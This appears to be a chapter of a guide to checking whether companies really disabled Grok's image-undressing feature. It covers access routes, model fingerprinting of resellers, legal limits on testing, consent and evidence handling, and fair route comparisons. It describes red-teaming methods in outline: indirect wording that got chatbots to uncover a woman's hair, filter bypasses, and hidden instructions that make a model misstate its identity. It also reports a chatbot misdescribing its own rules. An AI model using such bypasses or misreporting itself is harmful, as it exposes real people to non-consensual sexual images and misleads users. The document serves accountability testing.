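Statement 2 is the easiest to check because a harmless request is enough. If a free account tags Grok under a photograph of a teapot and gets an edited version back, the paywall has failed. The Associated Press found that free users could still edit images with the button, but that did not refute statement 2, which concerns only the reply account.

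Statement 6 covers the most products but is the hardest to test. Musk wrote that Grok "will refuse to produce anything illegal", according to CP24, and he did not limit this to X. A tester can check the first five statements just by looking at the picture, but would need a lawyer's opinion that a particular picture broke a particular law before calling statement 6 false.

X made no specific promise about xAI's API, other companies' products, or the standalone app outside the geoblocked countries. A revealing picture from one of those routes would not contradict statements 1 to 5, but it would show that the harm was still possible, which probably matters more to the person in the photograph. A report should state separately whether the company kept its word and whether people can still get the harmful result.

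### Listing the routes

To check whether people can still use the harmful feature, the tester needs a route inventory, a list of every access route with the account types, regions and versions that apply to each. No single document contains all of this, and a company has little reason to publish one.

The product's own pages and app-store listings are the easiest place to start. In its British App Store listing for the Grok app, xAI invites people to upload images and ask Grok to edit them. The listing is for version 1.3.82 and names X Corp., the company that operates X, as the developer. This makes it harder for X to describe the app as somebody else's product, even though X's statement doesn't cover it. Another App Store page, for xAI's *Grok*, gives an age rating of 16+ and lists three paid tiers, SuperGrok Lite, SuperGrok and SuperGrok Heavy. Each tier may have different image tools,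 so "subscriber" is too vague as an account type.

Help pages and user reviews can show how routes are connected. One British reviewer complained that, after an update in January 2026, some app settings could be changed only on the website. An anonymous complaint is weak evidence, but a tester can check it in minutes. If it is right, a tester who sets up only the app may miss a setting that affects the result.

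Release notes and technology news help to date each route. By April 2025, X's phone app already had a menu for editing pictures in posts, opened by pressing and holding the picture, according to Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people's images with Grok* (2025). X added the button to its website only in December. The two controls look like one feature but arrived eight months apart, so the tester should list them separately until tests show that they behave alike. An old phone with automatic updates turned off is also useful for testing earlier versions of the app.

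The developer documentation for the API also gives the model's exact name. Searching for that name often works better than searching for the brand, because sellers tend to copy it into their own catalogues. Searching for "Grok Imagine Image" leads to Cloudflare and to *Xai Grok Imagine Image API*, the documentation of fal, another company that sells access to AI models. fal also offers a "playground", a web page where people can run the model without writing software. A tester who classed fal as a route only for programmers would miss the playground.

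Open Terms Archive, the source of *X focuses its automated enforcement on child protection in the UK*, records how companies change their published rules. Such archives can show what a company permitted on the day of a test, even if it has since rewritten the page.

For Grok's image editor, the inventory would start like this:

| Route | Account types | Version or date to record | Place in X's published statement |
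|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's public replies on X | Free, subscriber | Date and time of the reply | Named in the edit block, the paywall and the geoblock |
| Edit controls on pictures in X | Free, subscriber | Website button or press-and-hold menu; app version | Not named |
| Grok tab in X | Free, subscriber | Website or app; app version | Named in the geoblock only |
| Standalone Grok app | Free and each SuperGrok tier | iPhone or Android; app version | Not named |
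| Grok.com | No account, free and each SuperGrok tier | Date; model, if shown | Not named |
| xAI's API | Developer account | Exact model name | Not named |
| Resellers such as Cloudflare and fal | The reseller's own accounts | Model name in the reseller's catalogue | Not named |

A test cell is one combination of route, account type, region and request type. With two account types, two countries and two request types (editing and generating), these seven routes produce 56 cells. A small team can start with the cells that X's promises cover, then test the routes that most people use, and list the rest as untested.

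The inventory also needs a date, because the routes change. On 29 January 2026, two weeks after X's statement, xAI announced an API for making and editing videos with Grok Imagine, according to the AI news site TestingCatalog. iClarified's *xAI Launches 'Imagine Image 2.0' With Advanced Editing Tools for Grok* (2026) reported that in August the company released a new image-editing model on Grok's website and iPhone app. The article did not mention Android, so the two phone apps may have used different models for a time. In November, the Grok Imagine team moved image and video creation into the main Grok assistant, according to TecStudio's *Grok reúne criação de imagens e vídeos no mesmo assistente* (2026). A tester who repeated a February test now would be testing a different model through a different interface.

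### Routes that other firms run

Other companies can offer the capability in four ways. An API customer builds the model into its own product, often under its own brand. AdGreetz, for example, published a release note on its site about adding xAI's image model to generate and edit pictures. Some customers advertise their suppliers. An iPhone chat app from Neural Techlabs has ChatGPT, Grok and Claude in its title, which is a reason to add it to the inventory but doesn't show that it can edit photographs.

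A reseller, such as Cloudflare, sells access to the model itself. Cloudflare's catalogue page describes Grok Imagine Image, while xAI's developer page now describes version 2.0. The catalogue page may be out of date, or customers may still be able to use the older model.

Since late 2025, outside developers have also been able to publish apps that people use within a ChatGPT conversation. ChatGPT sends requests to these apps, sometimes without the user having named them. Each app runs on its developer's own server, so an image editor could rely on a model unconnected to OpenAI. Wang, Jha and Lin (2026), in *Confused ChatGPT*, used an automated program to collect the whole public directory and found that it had grown from 122 apps in December 2025 to 888 by early May 2026. March alone added 369, so a list made in February would have missed most of them. Testing every app by hand is impractical,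 but a program can at least pick out those whose descriptions mention editing photographs.

The last way is to download the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with them and a powerful enough computer can run the model without sending the company a request. The company can take down the download page, but it can't recall existing copies or force their owners to install a filter. A company that has published an image editor's weights can therefore say it has stopped offering the capability, but it can't truthfully say it has removed it. xAI's developer page describes its image models as a service that xAI runs, so this row of Grok's inventory is empty for now.

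### Finding out which model is behind a reseller

A reseller's catalogue is only a claim about what the customer gets. The reseller controls where each request goes and can save money by secretly sending some requests to a cheaper model. Asking the chatbot which model it is isn't a reliable check, because a hidden instruction can make it give another model's name.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that identifies text models by the limits of what each one knows. All good models know the common facts, and none answers consistently about the most obscure ones. For some questions in between, a particular model keeps giving the same answer, sometimes a wrong one, while other models answer differently. A repeated mistake about the boiling point of a little-known chemical can therefore serve as a fingerprint for that model.

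The tester first asks the official API to propose such facts, and keeps only the questions that it answers consistently when the settings change. The tester then puts the questions to the official API again and counts how often it departs from its own earlier answers. From this count the method calculates *p*₀, a cautious upper limit on the model's normal rate of disagreement with itself (the upper end of a one-sided 99% confidence interval). Finally, the reseller gets the same questions. If it gives *n* usable answers and *k* of them disagree with the stored ones, the method calculates the probability of seeing at least *k* disagreements by chance:

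P(X ≥ *k*), where X ~ Binomial(*n*, *p*₀)

The method flags the reseller if this probability is below 5%. For example, the team had 681 questions for Claude Opus 4.6, and the official version's own answers differed from each other on 4.3% of them. That gives a *p*₀ of roughly 6.4%, so the test would flag a reseller only if its answers differed from the official version's on at least about 55 questions, or 8%.

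In controlled trials across 16 models, the method detected all 155 substitutions of a cheaper or similarly priced model and raised no false alarms when the team retested each model against itself. A later round of 28 retests also produced no false alarms. When the team gave 15 other models a hidden instruction to call themselves Claude Opus 4.6, each model's answers still matched its own fingerprint. Checking one seller's copy of GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive of the newer models tested, cost about 67 cents once the questions were ready.

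The team then checked 42 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as sold by one platform) on eleven reselling platforms, and flagged 12. Ten of these were supposed to be expensive Claude models, with Opus 4.6 flagged on seven of the ten platforms that sold it and Sonnet 4.6 on three of eleven. The other two were GLM-4.7. The team flagged no seller of GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 or Gemini 3 Flash. On seven platforms that sold Opus at two prices, it flagged the cheaper version five times and the more expensive version once. One would expect this pattern if some sellers were cutting costs.

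Some of the flags are much stronger than others. One supposed Opus endpoint disagreed on 47.9% of the questions, which normal variation can't explain, but two others were close to the threshold, at 8.2% and 9.0%. The team did not present the platforms as a random sample, so the study doesn't show that 29% of all resellers substitute models. The team also kept the platforms anonymous, so the results don't show anything about Cloudflare or fal in particular.

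A flag shows an inconsistency but not its cause. The reseller may have used a different model, or the official model may have changed since the tester recorded its answers. When Fang and colleagues retested the official GLM-5 after six months, its rate of disagreement with its earlier answers had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%. The tester should therefore retest the official API on the same day as the reseller.

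Even if the fingerprint matches, the seller might still be diverting some requests to another model. In simulations with two rounds of questions, the method reliably caught substitution by a budget model only when the seller diverted at least 15% to 34% of requests, depending on the pair of models. A seller could also route requests by subject, using the genuine model for questions about chemistry and another for sexual material. The fingerprint would match even though a different model handled the sexual material.

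The fingerprint relies on answers to factual questions, which the image model behind Grok's image editor does not produce. It can identify the chat model that processes a request, but another model may generate the picture. A tester can send the same harmless edits to xAI's API and to the reseller, compare the results, and ask both companies in writing which version is in use. The report should describe this as weaker evidence than a fingerprint.

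Suppose the reseller's model doesn't match and the route produces a forbidden picture. The tester can report that this seller's product, sold under the Grok name, still produces the harm, but can't conclude that xAI's model produced it or that xAI's safeguards failed. If the unmatched route refuses every request, that doesn't show xAI's safeguards work, since the refusals may come from another company's model. Either way, the tester should record the result in a separate row under the seller's name and leave it out of any failure rate for xAI.

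### Who decides where the product ends

Companies also choose which products to examine when they assess their own risks. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that X has produced three yearly risk reports under the Act, and that none of them mentioned or assessed Grok. One report treated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

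Vergnolle, a legal scholar, examined the corporate and technical links between X and Grok and found that Grok comes in three variants. She argues that Grok is either part of X's own service or a related system, and that X should have assessed it in either case. The European Commission has not yet settled the question, and regulators' powers over the standalone products are less certain than their powers over X. X left the chatbot out of its reports altogether. It might answer that the earliest reports came before people could edit each other's pictures on the platform, but that could justify omitting only the editing feature. A tester who started from X's reports would have had no Grok routes to test, so it is better to compile the inventory before reading the company's own assessment.

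A narrow legal definition can exclude products in a similar way. In January, the British government said its planned ban on "nudification" apps would apply only to apps whose primary purpose is nudification. SWGfL, a British online-safety charity, objected in *Grok Restricts Undressing Features But Only Where It Is Deemed Illegal* that a service could escape the ban by calling undressing one of its many features, although the harm would be identical.

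Companies can reasonably object that they can't be responsible for every product built on their models. xAI does not know who is using a customer's app or whether the person in a photograph has agreed to the edit. Some customers have ordinary reasons to show revealing clothing, such as selling swimwear. A seller may also use a company's name without using its model, and the KBF results make this a realistic concern. If the law or public opinion held companies responsible for everything built on their models, some might close their APIs to small developers, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

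How strong this objection is depends on who can stop the request. It is strong for weights that other people have already downloaded, although the company chose to publish them. It is much weaker when a reseller passes every request to xAI, because xAI can filter those requests on its own servers or cut off the reseller. xAI also doesn't know whether the person in a photograph on X has consented, yet X promised to block revealing edits there. A swimwear shop might need an exception, but xAI could grant one to a customer it had checked.

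The inventory should therefore have another column for whether the original company, the seller or only the person running the model can stop a request. If a forbidden picture comes from a route the original company controls, it could have prevented the picture, whether or not its announcement covered that route. If only someone else could have stopped the request, the picture still shows that the capability is available, but it is not evidence that the company failed to disable something it controlled.

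## What testers may lawfully and ethically do

A tester can check Grok's paywall with a harmless request, such as editing a picture of a teapot. Checking whether Grok still undresses people requires asking it to undress someone, and if the block has failed, the test itself creates a sexual image of that person. An adult can agree to this in advance, but a child can't, and a sexual image of a child would generally be illegal whatever the tester's motive. The law therefore determines which checks a tester can run directly and which need indirect evidence.

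Testers do not use images of children, real or invented, or images of adults whom the request describes as younger than they are. This rule holds even if the company's claim is specifically about protecting children.

Deleting the picture after a test doesn't solve the problem. The Stanford researchers Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt write in *Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that this material does harm as soon as it is created, whereas other synthetic content does harm only when it is shared. Similarly, British law now makes it an offence to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, even if nobody else sees it.

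### Child sexual abuse material in British and American law

In Britain, it is illegal to create, possess or distribute child sexual abuse images, including AI-generated ones, according to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. That includes images of wholly invented children. A tester who produced such an image by accident would still risk committing an offence, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025). The government lists defences only for the regulator Ofcom and the intelligence agencies, so these would not protect a journalist or an academic.

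American law depends more on the image itself. *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) explains that the constitutional right to free speech protects some AI-generated abuse material but not, for example, faked pornographic images of teenage girls. In 2002, the Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-generated images that involved no real child. Prosecutors can still use another federal law, section 1466A, if the image meets the legal standard for obscenity, according to Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?*. They used it in United States v. Anderegg against a defendant accused of making obscene pictures of fictional minors with the image model Stable Diffusion, and the court allowed the production charge to proceed.

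A tester can't safely rely on the constitutional exception, because nobody knows beforehand what image a model will return, whether the face will resemble a real child, or whether a jury will consider the result obscene. A tester whose request succeeds has also produced an image, which puts them closer to the defendant in Anderegg than to someone who came across one online.

Downloaded models create further legal risks. In *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse*, Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026) warn that people who provide a generative model, including researchers, may face criminal liability for what users make with it. One of the paper's authors works for Bavaria's cybercrime prosecution office. A research group should take legal advice before hosting a model for others to test. Britain has also passed a law making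 it an offence to make, possess or supply a tool made or adapted to create abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence was not yet in force in late August 2026. Once it is, even keeping a copy for study will be legally risky without a defence.

### Intimate images of adults

Since 6 February 2026, it has been an offence in England and Wales to create an intimate image of an adult without their consent. The law covers images that only appear to show the person, so it applies to AI edits. Requesting the creation of such an image is a separate offence, which matters to a tester who asks a contractor or colleague to run the requests. The EU's prohibition is aimed at the companies that provide the AI systems.

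The published January tests of Grok in Britain took place before the offence came into force, so anyone repeating them now faces stricter rules. Before sending a request, the tester needs written consent that covers both the use of the photograph and any sexual image that may result. Some bikini edits may fall outside the offence because people wear bikinis in public, but that is a question for a lawyer and not a good reason to skip written consent.

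### Schemes for authorised testing

Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows ministers to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence when they test directly for illegal material. The defence could cover making and possessing abuse images of children, and creating, requesting or sharing intimate images of adults, so it could also protect an authorised tester checking an undressing feature. Companies had been "legally blocked" from such tests or faced significant legal risk, according to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), and so could not tell when their safeguards failed.

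The power took effect on 29 June 2026, but the scheme doesn't yet appear to protect anyone, because ministers don't seem to have made the regulations it needs. They must draft these, get Parliament's approval and then authorise each tester. The regulations can set conditions and fees for an authorisation, let ministers suspend or withdraw it, and make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine.

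The government intends to authorise only a small number of organisations, such as AI developers and charities, according to *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* by the government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI is helping the Home Office design the scheme's conditions. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* gives the Internet Watch Foundation as an example of a charity that ministers could choose. Journalists and most academics will probably remain outside the scheme. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* described the plan as a way to assess models before release, but the Act's definition of testing is not limited to that stage. So an authorised charity could check a product after its maker announced a fix, although the conditions might restrict what it could publish.

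As of September 2025, the United States had no federal exemption for adversarial testing, according to *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025). Some states, such as Arkansas, exempt this testing from their own laws on possessing abuse material, but they can't protect anyone from federal prosecution. Pfefferkorn told Mithani that testers work "with one hand tied behind their backs" while offenders don't limit themselves. In January 2026, during the Grok scandal, she urged Congress in a New York Times article to hold hearings on a legal safe harbour, which would protect people who test within set rules from prosecution. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* quotes her argument that current law doesn't properly distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users.

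Pfefferkorn would prefer a narrow federal statute. The Justice Department could act faster by publishing a letter promising not to prosecute. It set a precedent in 2022, when it adopted a policy against charging good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. But a later administration could withdraw such a promise, as it could an executive order. Private agreements between the department and individual companies would be hard to extend to the whole industry.

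The main objection to a safe harbour is that offenders could pose as safety testers. To prevent this, Pfefferkorn proposes protecting only people a company employs or has under contract. That would probably keep most impostors out, but it would also exclude the reporters and independent auditors who check whether a company's announcement is true.

Legal risk explains little of what went wrong with Grok's edits of adults in January. Reuters reporters tested Grok with their own photographs, and xAI could have done the same with photographs of willing staff. The argument for a safe harbour is much stronger for child sexual abuse material, because the substitutes for testing directly are weak.

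### Substitutes and what they show

Photographs of the testers themselves are the simplest substitute. They show whether a route will alter a picture of a real person, which X promised to prevent, and the person most affected has chosen to take part. The reporters could tell Grok that the subject had not agreed, to test its response to an abusive request without abusing anyone. But a newsroom has a limited range of faces, and junior staff may find it hard to refuse an editor who asks to use their photograph. Tests on reporters who aren't famous also don't show whether the company has added special protection for celebrities.

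Recruiting consenting adults gives the tester a wider range of ages, skin colours and body types. The consent form should state which routes the tester will use, what kinds of picture may result, who will see them and when the tester will delete them. Volunteers can withdraw, but the tester can't promise that the company will erase its copies. If a test of Grok's public replies produces a picture, Grok publishes it on X, so most volunteers would be sensible to refuse that route. The tester could then report the route as untested or count only images that other users have already made public.

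Invented adult faces let a tester run hundreds of requests without using anyone's photograph. They should look clearly middle-aged, so that no result could appear to show a minor. The tester can compare the app, the website and the API by sending the same set of faces to each. The results are weaker evidence that X broke its promise, because X restricted only images of real people. If Grok undresses an invented person in an image that looks like an ordinary photograph, the tester has reason to suspect that it would do the same to a real person, but needs at least a few photographs of consenting adults to confirm it.

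Harmless requests near the boundary, such as changing a winter coat into a summer shirt, carry the least risk. If one succeeds, the tester learns that the route works and that the editor will change a person's clothes, but not whether it would make a harmful edit. A refusal is harder to interpret because the company may have blocked all edits of people, or the filter may be overcautious.

Indirect testing for abuse material relies on a similar inference. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child-protection technology, suggests that a model able to depict both children and nude adults could combine the two. Removing one of these abilities may not be easy. The computer scientist Elissa Redmiles told Mithani that, in preliminary research, her team automatically filtered out about 94% of a model's training data for a concept such as images of children, and the model could still produce a picture of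 a child wearing glasses. Filtering training data therefore doesn't prove that a model is safe. The inference also applies only to the model, so testers can't use it to determine which routes the company has blocked.

A tester can also record only whether the product refused each request, without opening or keeping the pictures. In lawful tests with consenting adults, this protects the volunteers and spares the staff who would otherwise review the images. It doesn't make an illegal test legal, because the image already exists by the time the software records the result. It also loses information about what the pictures show. Grok answered some of Reuters' requests with pictures of different people, and a program that counted every returned picture as a failure of the block would have misclassified those cases.

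Companies could make this method much more useful by offering a test mode that applies every filter on requests but stops before the model generates an image. Testers could then send a far wider range of lawful requests and learn where each one was blocked. They would have to trust that the test mode matched the live product, and they would learn nothing about the filter that checks finished images.

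None of these substitutes can show that a product won't produce child sexual abuse material. An outside tester can report that the same route generates undressed images of consenting adults, which is a reason for concern. The tester can leave the question of whether it also produces abuse material to authorised testers, hotlines and people with access to the company's own records.

### Storing, reporting and deleting evidence

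The tester needs to decide how to handle the pictures before sending the first request. Lawful images of consenting adults belong in encrypted storage that only a few named people can open, separate from the log of requests and results. A published report can describe the pictures or show heavily obscured versions if the volunteer has agreed. The tester sets a deletion date that leaves the company time to dispute the findings, and records the deletion when it happens. The tester can keep the log, since later testers will need it.

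Suspected child sexual abuse images need a different procedure. The tester stops the run and does not take a screenshot, copy the file or send it to an editor, a colleague or the company. The tester writes down the time, route, account and web address, then contacts the Internet Watch Foundation's hotline in Britain or the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children's in the United States. AI Forensics did much the same with the suspected material it found in January. If a copy is already on the tester's device, the tester should immediately ask a lawyer or the police for advice, because keeping the file may be a crime and deleting it may destroy evidence.

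The tester rarely needs to keep a copy for investigators. Since 2024, American companies have had to preserve what they report to NCMEC for a year, although this helps only if the company noticed the image and reported it. *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, guidance from the Tech Coalition, an industry group, recommends agreeing on reporting procedures in advance. One precise report is better than several duplicates, because the American system was already receiving more than 30 million reports a year, as Pfefferkorn noted in 2024.

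### Terms of service, bans and lawsuits

A test can be legal and still break the company's rules. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, AI companies' policies don't allow researchers to jailbreak systems such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, even to assess security threats. The usual penalty is losing the account. That can ruin a comparison halfway through, particularly if one login works on several routes, so testers should save each result as they go. Opening new accounts to get round a ban would break more rules and make it easy for the company to discredit the findings.

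In July 2026, xAI went further and sued a user. Reuters' *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (2026) reports that xAI filed the case in a federal court in Texas against a South Carolina man whom police had arrested in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. xAI alleges that he used Grok to create child sexual abuse material. Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* reports that the complaint accuses him of bypassing Grok's safeguards in "repeated, deliberate, and unconscionable violations" of the company's terms, and says the case is probably the first of its kind. The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* notes that xAI was also defending itself in several courts against claims over images Grok had made.

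The alleged conduct is nothing like responsible testing, but the legal argument is more worrying for researchers, because "bypassing safeguards in breach of the terms" also describes a jailbreak test with a consenting adult's photograph. A court would probably view such a test very differently from the alleged conduct, but a small research group might not be able to afford the court case. This is another reason to begin with ordinary use.

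X has already sued researchers who collected its data. In July 2023 it sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the group that later estimated how many sexualized images Grok had made. According to Kolodny's *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk’s X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*, X accused the Center of running a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers. It also claimed that the Center had broken its terms by scraping (collecting posts with automated software). A federal judge in California dismissed the case on 25 March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech".

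The dismissal is encouraging, but it didn't establish a general right to scrape. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp.'s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers* describes the argument the institute and its allies made to the court, that companies shouldn't be able to use contract claims to recover damages that stem only from criticism. A platform that could show scraping had damaged its servers would have a different case. The 2024 dismissal is the last clearly documented ruling, so anyone relying on it should ask a lawyer whether a higher court has since reviewed it.

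A lawsuit can be expensive even for testers who have done nothing wrong. Media Matters, an American watchdog that X has sued in several countries, said it had spent millions of dollars on the dispute. In December 2025 an appeals court allowed X's cases in Ireland and Singapore to continue, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025). The court ruled that Media Matters had waited too long to challenge them, a reason unrelated to the accuracy of its research.

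### Protection for researchers and access to data

In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking companies for a safe harbour for independent AI evaluation, so that researchers' protection would not depend on winning in court. *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, describes a legal safe harbour, in which companies promise not to sue people doing research in good faith, and a technical one, which protects their accounts from suspension. People who look for security flaws in ordinary software already have comparable protections. The US Copyright Office has clarified that common techniques for testing AI do not violate the ban on breaking digital locks, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. That clarification does not affect criminal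 law or a company's power to close an account.

Companies can reasonably object that an abuser who is caught will claim to be a researcher. With an undressing feature, wrongly accepting that claim could leave a real victim with no remedy. An independent body could reduce this risk by approving test plans and checking consent forms in advance, so that anyone who later claimed to be doing research would need a record of that approval. The company shouldn't choose the body alone, since it has an interest in rejecting its critics.

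Researchers can answer some questions from platform data without sending any test requests. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to let qualifying researchers use publicly accessible data to study risks to society in the EU. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request internal data. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Act, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

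Platforms can ask the regulator to amend a request for internal data if it would expose trade secrets or weaken the security of their service. They also object on privacy grounds, which is reasonable here because a collection of Grok's edits would contain sexual images of people who never agreed to be studied. But platforms can also use privacy as an excuse to exclude critics. In 2021, Facebook cited privacy when it disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising. An official at the Federal Trade Commission replied that the company's privacy settlement with the agency did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research.

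To check whether a feature is disabled, researchers often need counts more than pictures. X could supply daily totals, from before and after 14 January, of the edits on each route that its own filters classed as sexual. Researchers would still have to question the filters' accuracy, but nobody would need to make or look at another image.

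## Building a test that compares routes fairly

Once a tester has willing volunteers and lawful requests, they need to compare routes fairly, by changing the route and keeping everything else as steady as possible. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, used APIs to test how chatbots handled false claims. Google objected that the charity had reached out-of-date Gemini models through a developer channel, and said that when Google put the same claims to the Gemini website, they "were consistently debunked". But Google's retest apparently changed the route, the model version and the date together, so nobody could tell which of the three had changed the answers.

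### The Stanford design

The best published template is the Stanford study by Wang and colleagues, which compared websites with APIs for seven systems: two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude, and Gemini 3 Flash in its fast and thinking modes. The team used nine benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. Six tested general abilities such as arithmetic, science and common sense, and the other three tested social bias, factual reliability and sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user regardless of the merits. The six general benchmarks contain 28,659 questions, far too many to enter through a website, so the team used 858 that earlier research had found especially informative.

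The team opened new accounts and used the same subscription and settings for every account with a given provider. It asked every question five times through each route and spread the five trials across several accounts, so that one unusual account could not decide the result. Each trial started in a browser profile with no cookies or history, and the team asked each question in a new chat. It switched off memory and web search, except in Gemini, where search could not be switched off. Each Gemini request therefore began with an instruction not to use search.

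To keep the timing equal, a program held every session until all of them had selected the right model, opened a new chat and prepared the question. It then sent the question on every route within seconds. Otherwise, a company could update its model between the website test and the API test, and the update would look like a difference between routes.

Finally, the team stripped the website answers to plain text and scored both sets with the same software. Researchers checked 1,280 of the answers by hand and agreed with the software on 98.7% of them.

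The API answers were 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average than the website answers, and more consistent. Two attempts at the same question got the same score 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% on the website. The difference between routes varied a lot by model and test. GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 19 points higher through the API on one common-sense test, while GPT 5.3 Instant did better on the website on another common-sense test and on the social bias test.

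The team then tried to make the APIs behave like the websites. Changing the randomness settings made no significant difference to accuracy, and changing the amount of reasoning mattered in only one of eight comparisons. Adding the websites' hidden instructions made the APIs about as inconsistent as the websites, but didn't close the accuracy gap. This gap is a problem for tools that imitate a website through its API. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes one that approximates ChatGPT's website by combining OpenAI's moderation service with answers from GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. That tool may be useful for spotting changes over time, but a tester has to use the website itself to check a claim about it.

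Wang and colleagues measured benchmark performance and did not test blocked features, so their 3.4 points can't be read as a difference in failure rates. Their sycophancy results are the most relevant here, because a product's hidden instructions and safety rules can shape that behaviour. Sycophancy was 11.9 points higher on the websites, the largest gap of the nine. This suggests that refusals may differ between routes more than arithmetic does, but only a direct test can show whether they do.

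### Studies that compared refusals and moderation

In the closest such test, a comparison of ChatGPT and Gemini by Lipphardt and colleagues, the measured gap between website and API depended on who or what labelled the answers. Human annotators found a much smaller gap than the AI judge GPT-4o did. A second AI judge, Claude Haiku, disagreed with the humans even more, rating ChatGPT's website as the more restricted route in 78% of pairs, against 3% for the humans. A program trained to classify single answers flagged 89% of Gemini's API answers as moderated and 78% of its website answers, the reverse of the overall pattern.

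The team also used the same introductory sentence on both routes, but sent it to the API as a system instruction and pasted it into the user's message on the website. Models can treat system instructions and user messages differently, so some of the gap between the routes may come from this choice.

Other studies found large differences in both directions. In the pilot for *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025), a psychology experiment on GPT-4o, refusals were "practically constant" through the API and extremely rare on ChatGPT's website. The researchers couldn't explain the difference and moved the main experiment to the website. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, the pseudo-science study that found Grok's web and API answers diverging, also found that GPT-4.1 endorsed the false claim more strongly through the API, by 22 points, while Gemini 3 Pro endorsed it more strongly on the web, by 21.

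For *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) collected 57,000 answers from four chatbots. One of their measures was how often a chatbot told both people in the same quarrel that they were not at fault. ChatGPT did this 24 percentage points more often on its website than by API, but DeepSeek did it 39 points less often. Wang and colleagues used the same measure on a ChatGPT model that both teams label 5.3, and found it 3 points less sycophantic on the website, a difference small enough to be chance. Wang and colleagues used business accounts and tested 100 quarrels, against 1,000 for Klem and Peters. Neither paper explains why the results differ for what seems to be the same product, so a tester should report the account type and dates with every result.

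### Choosing the cells

The first step is to choose the test cells from the route inventory. Common Sense Media (2026), an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested Grok through the phone app, the website and the public account on X, with accounts representing users aged 13 to 17. This design covers both route and user age, which matters when a company says it protects teenagers everywhere.

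The easiest starting point is a baseline cell for each route, such as a direct request in English, in a new conversation, for a still image of a woman. The tester then varies one feature at a time. Testing every combination of five features with two options each would take 32 cells per route, or 224 for the seven routes in Grok's inventory. Changing one feature at a time takes six cells per route, or 42 in total. The shorter plan could miss a weakness that appears only when two features combine, such as video requests in Greek, but a small team can finish it.

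Testers should also start with default settings, because an announcement that a feature is gone is about what people encounter in ordinary use. If the routes differ, a second run with matched settings can help explain why. Klem and Peters matched settings by setting Gemini's API to low reasoning effort, like the website's fast mode, which is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the route.

### Fixing and varying the requests

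Before sending any requests, the tester decides on the full set of requests, the photographs, the sending order and the rules for judging results, and saves a dated copy of all of these. The tester then sends the same words and image file through every route. Otherwise, a tester who is refused on the website may instinctively soften the next request, and end up comparing a blunt request on one route with a polite one on another.

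The wording of a request can determine whether a chatbot refuses it. SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026) describes a Guardian test, published on 1 October 2026, in which reporter Johana Bhuiyan gave four chatbots an AI-generated picture of a woman in a hijab and asked them to remove the hijab. ChatGPT and Grok did so. Gemini refused, but when asked to make the woman look more "western", it showed her with her hair uncovered. A tester who sent only the direct request would have recorded Gemini as safe.

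The set should therefore include direct requests, which name the change, and indirect ones, which imply it. If the Guardian sent each wording only once, chance could explain some of the difference. It may also have sent the second request in the same conversation as the first, which could have affected the response. A planned test would send each wording several times, always in a new conversation.

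The Guardian also asked for other edits, which helped show what each product would refuse to do. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026) reports that ChatGPT removed a Sikh man's turban and a nun's habit, but ChatGPT and Grok declined to remove a woman's dress. ChatGPT explained that doing so would expose her body. Gemini's explanation was less reliable. It said that it could not remove head coverings from photographs of real people, although the woman was not real, and it later removed the nun's habit. Testers should treat a chatbot's account of its own rules as something to check, not as a finding.

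Indirect wording can still be ordinary use, but deliberate attacks belong in a separate category. Determined users have got past the filters of recent image models from OpenAI and Google, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026). A published report can give each request's category and result without printing wording that others could reuse.

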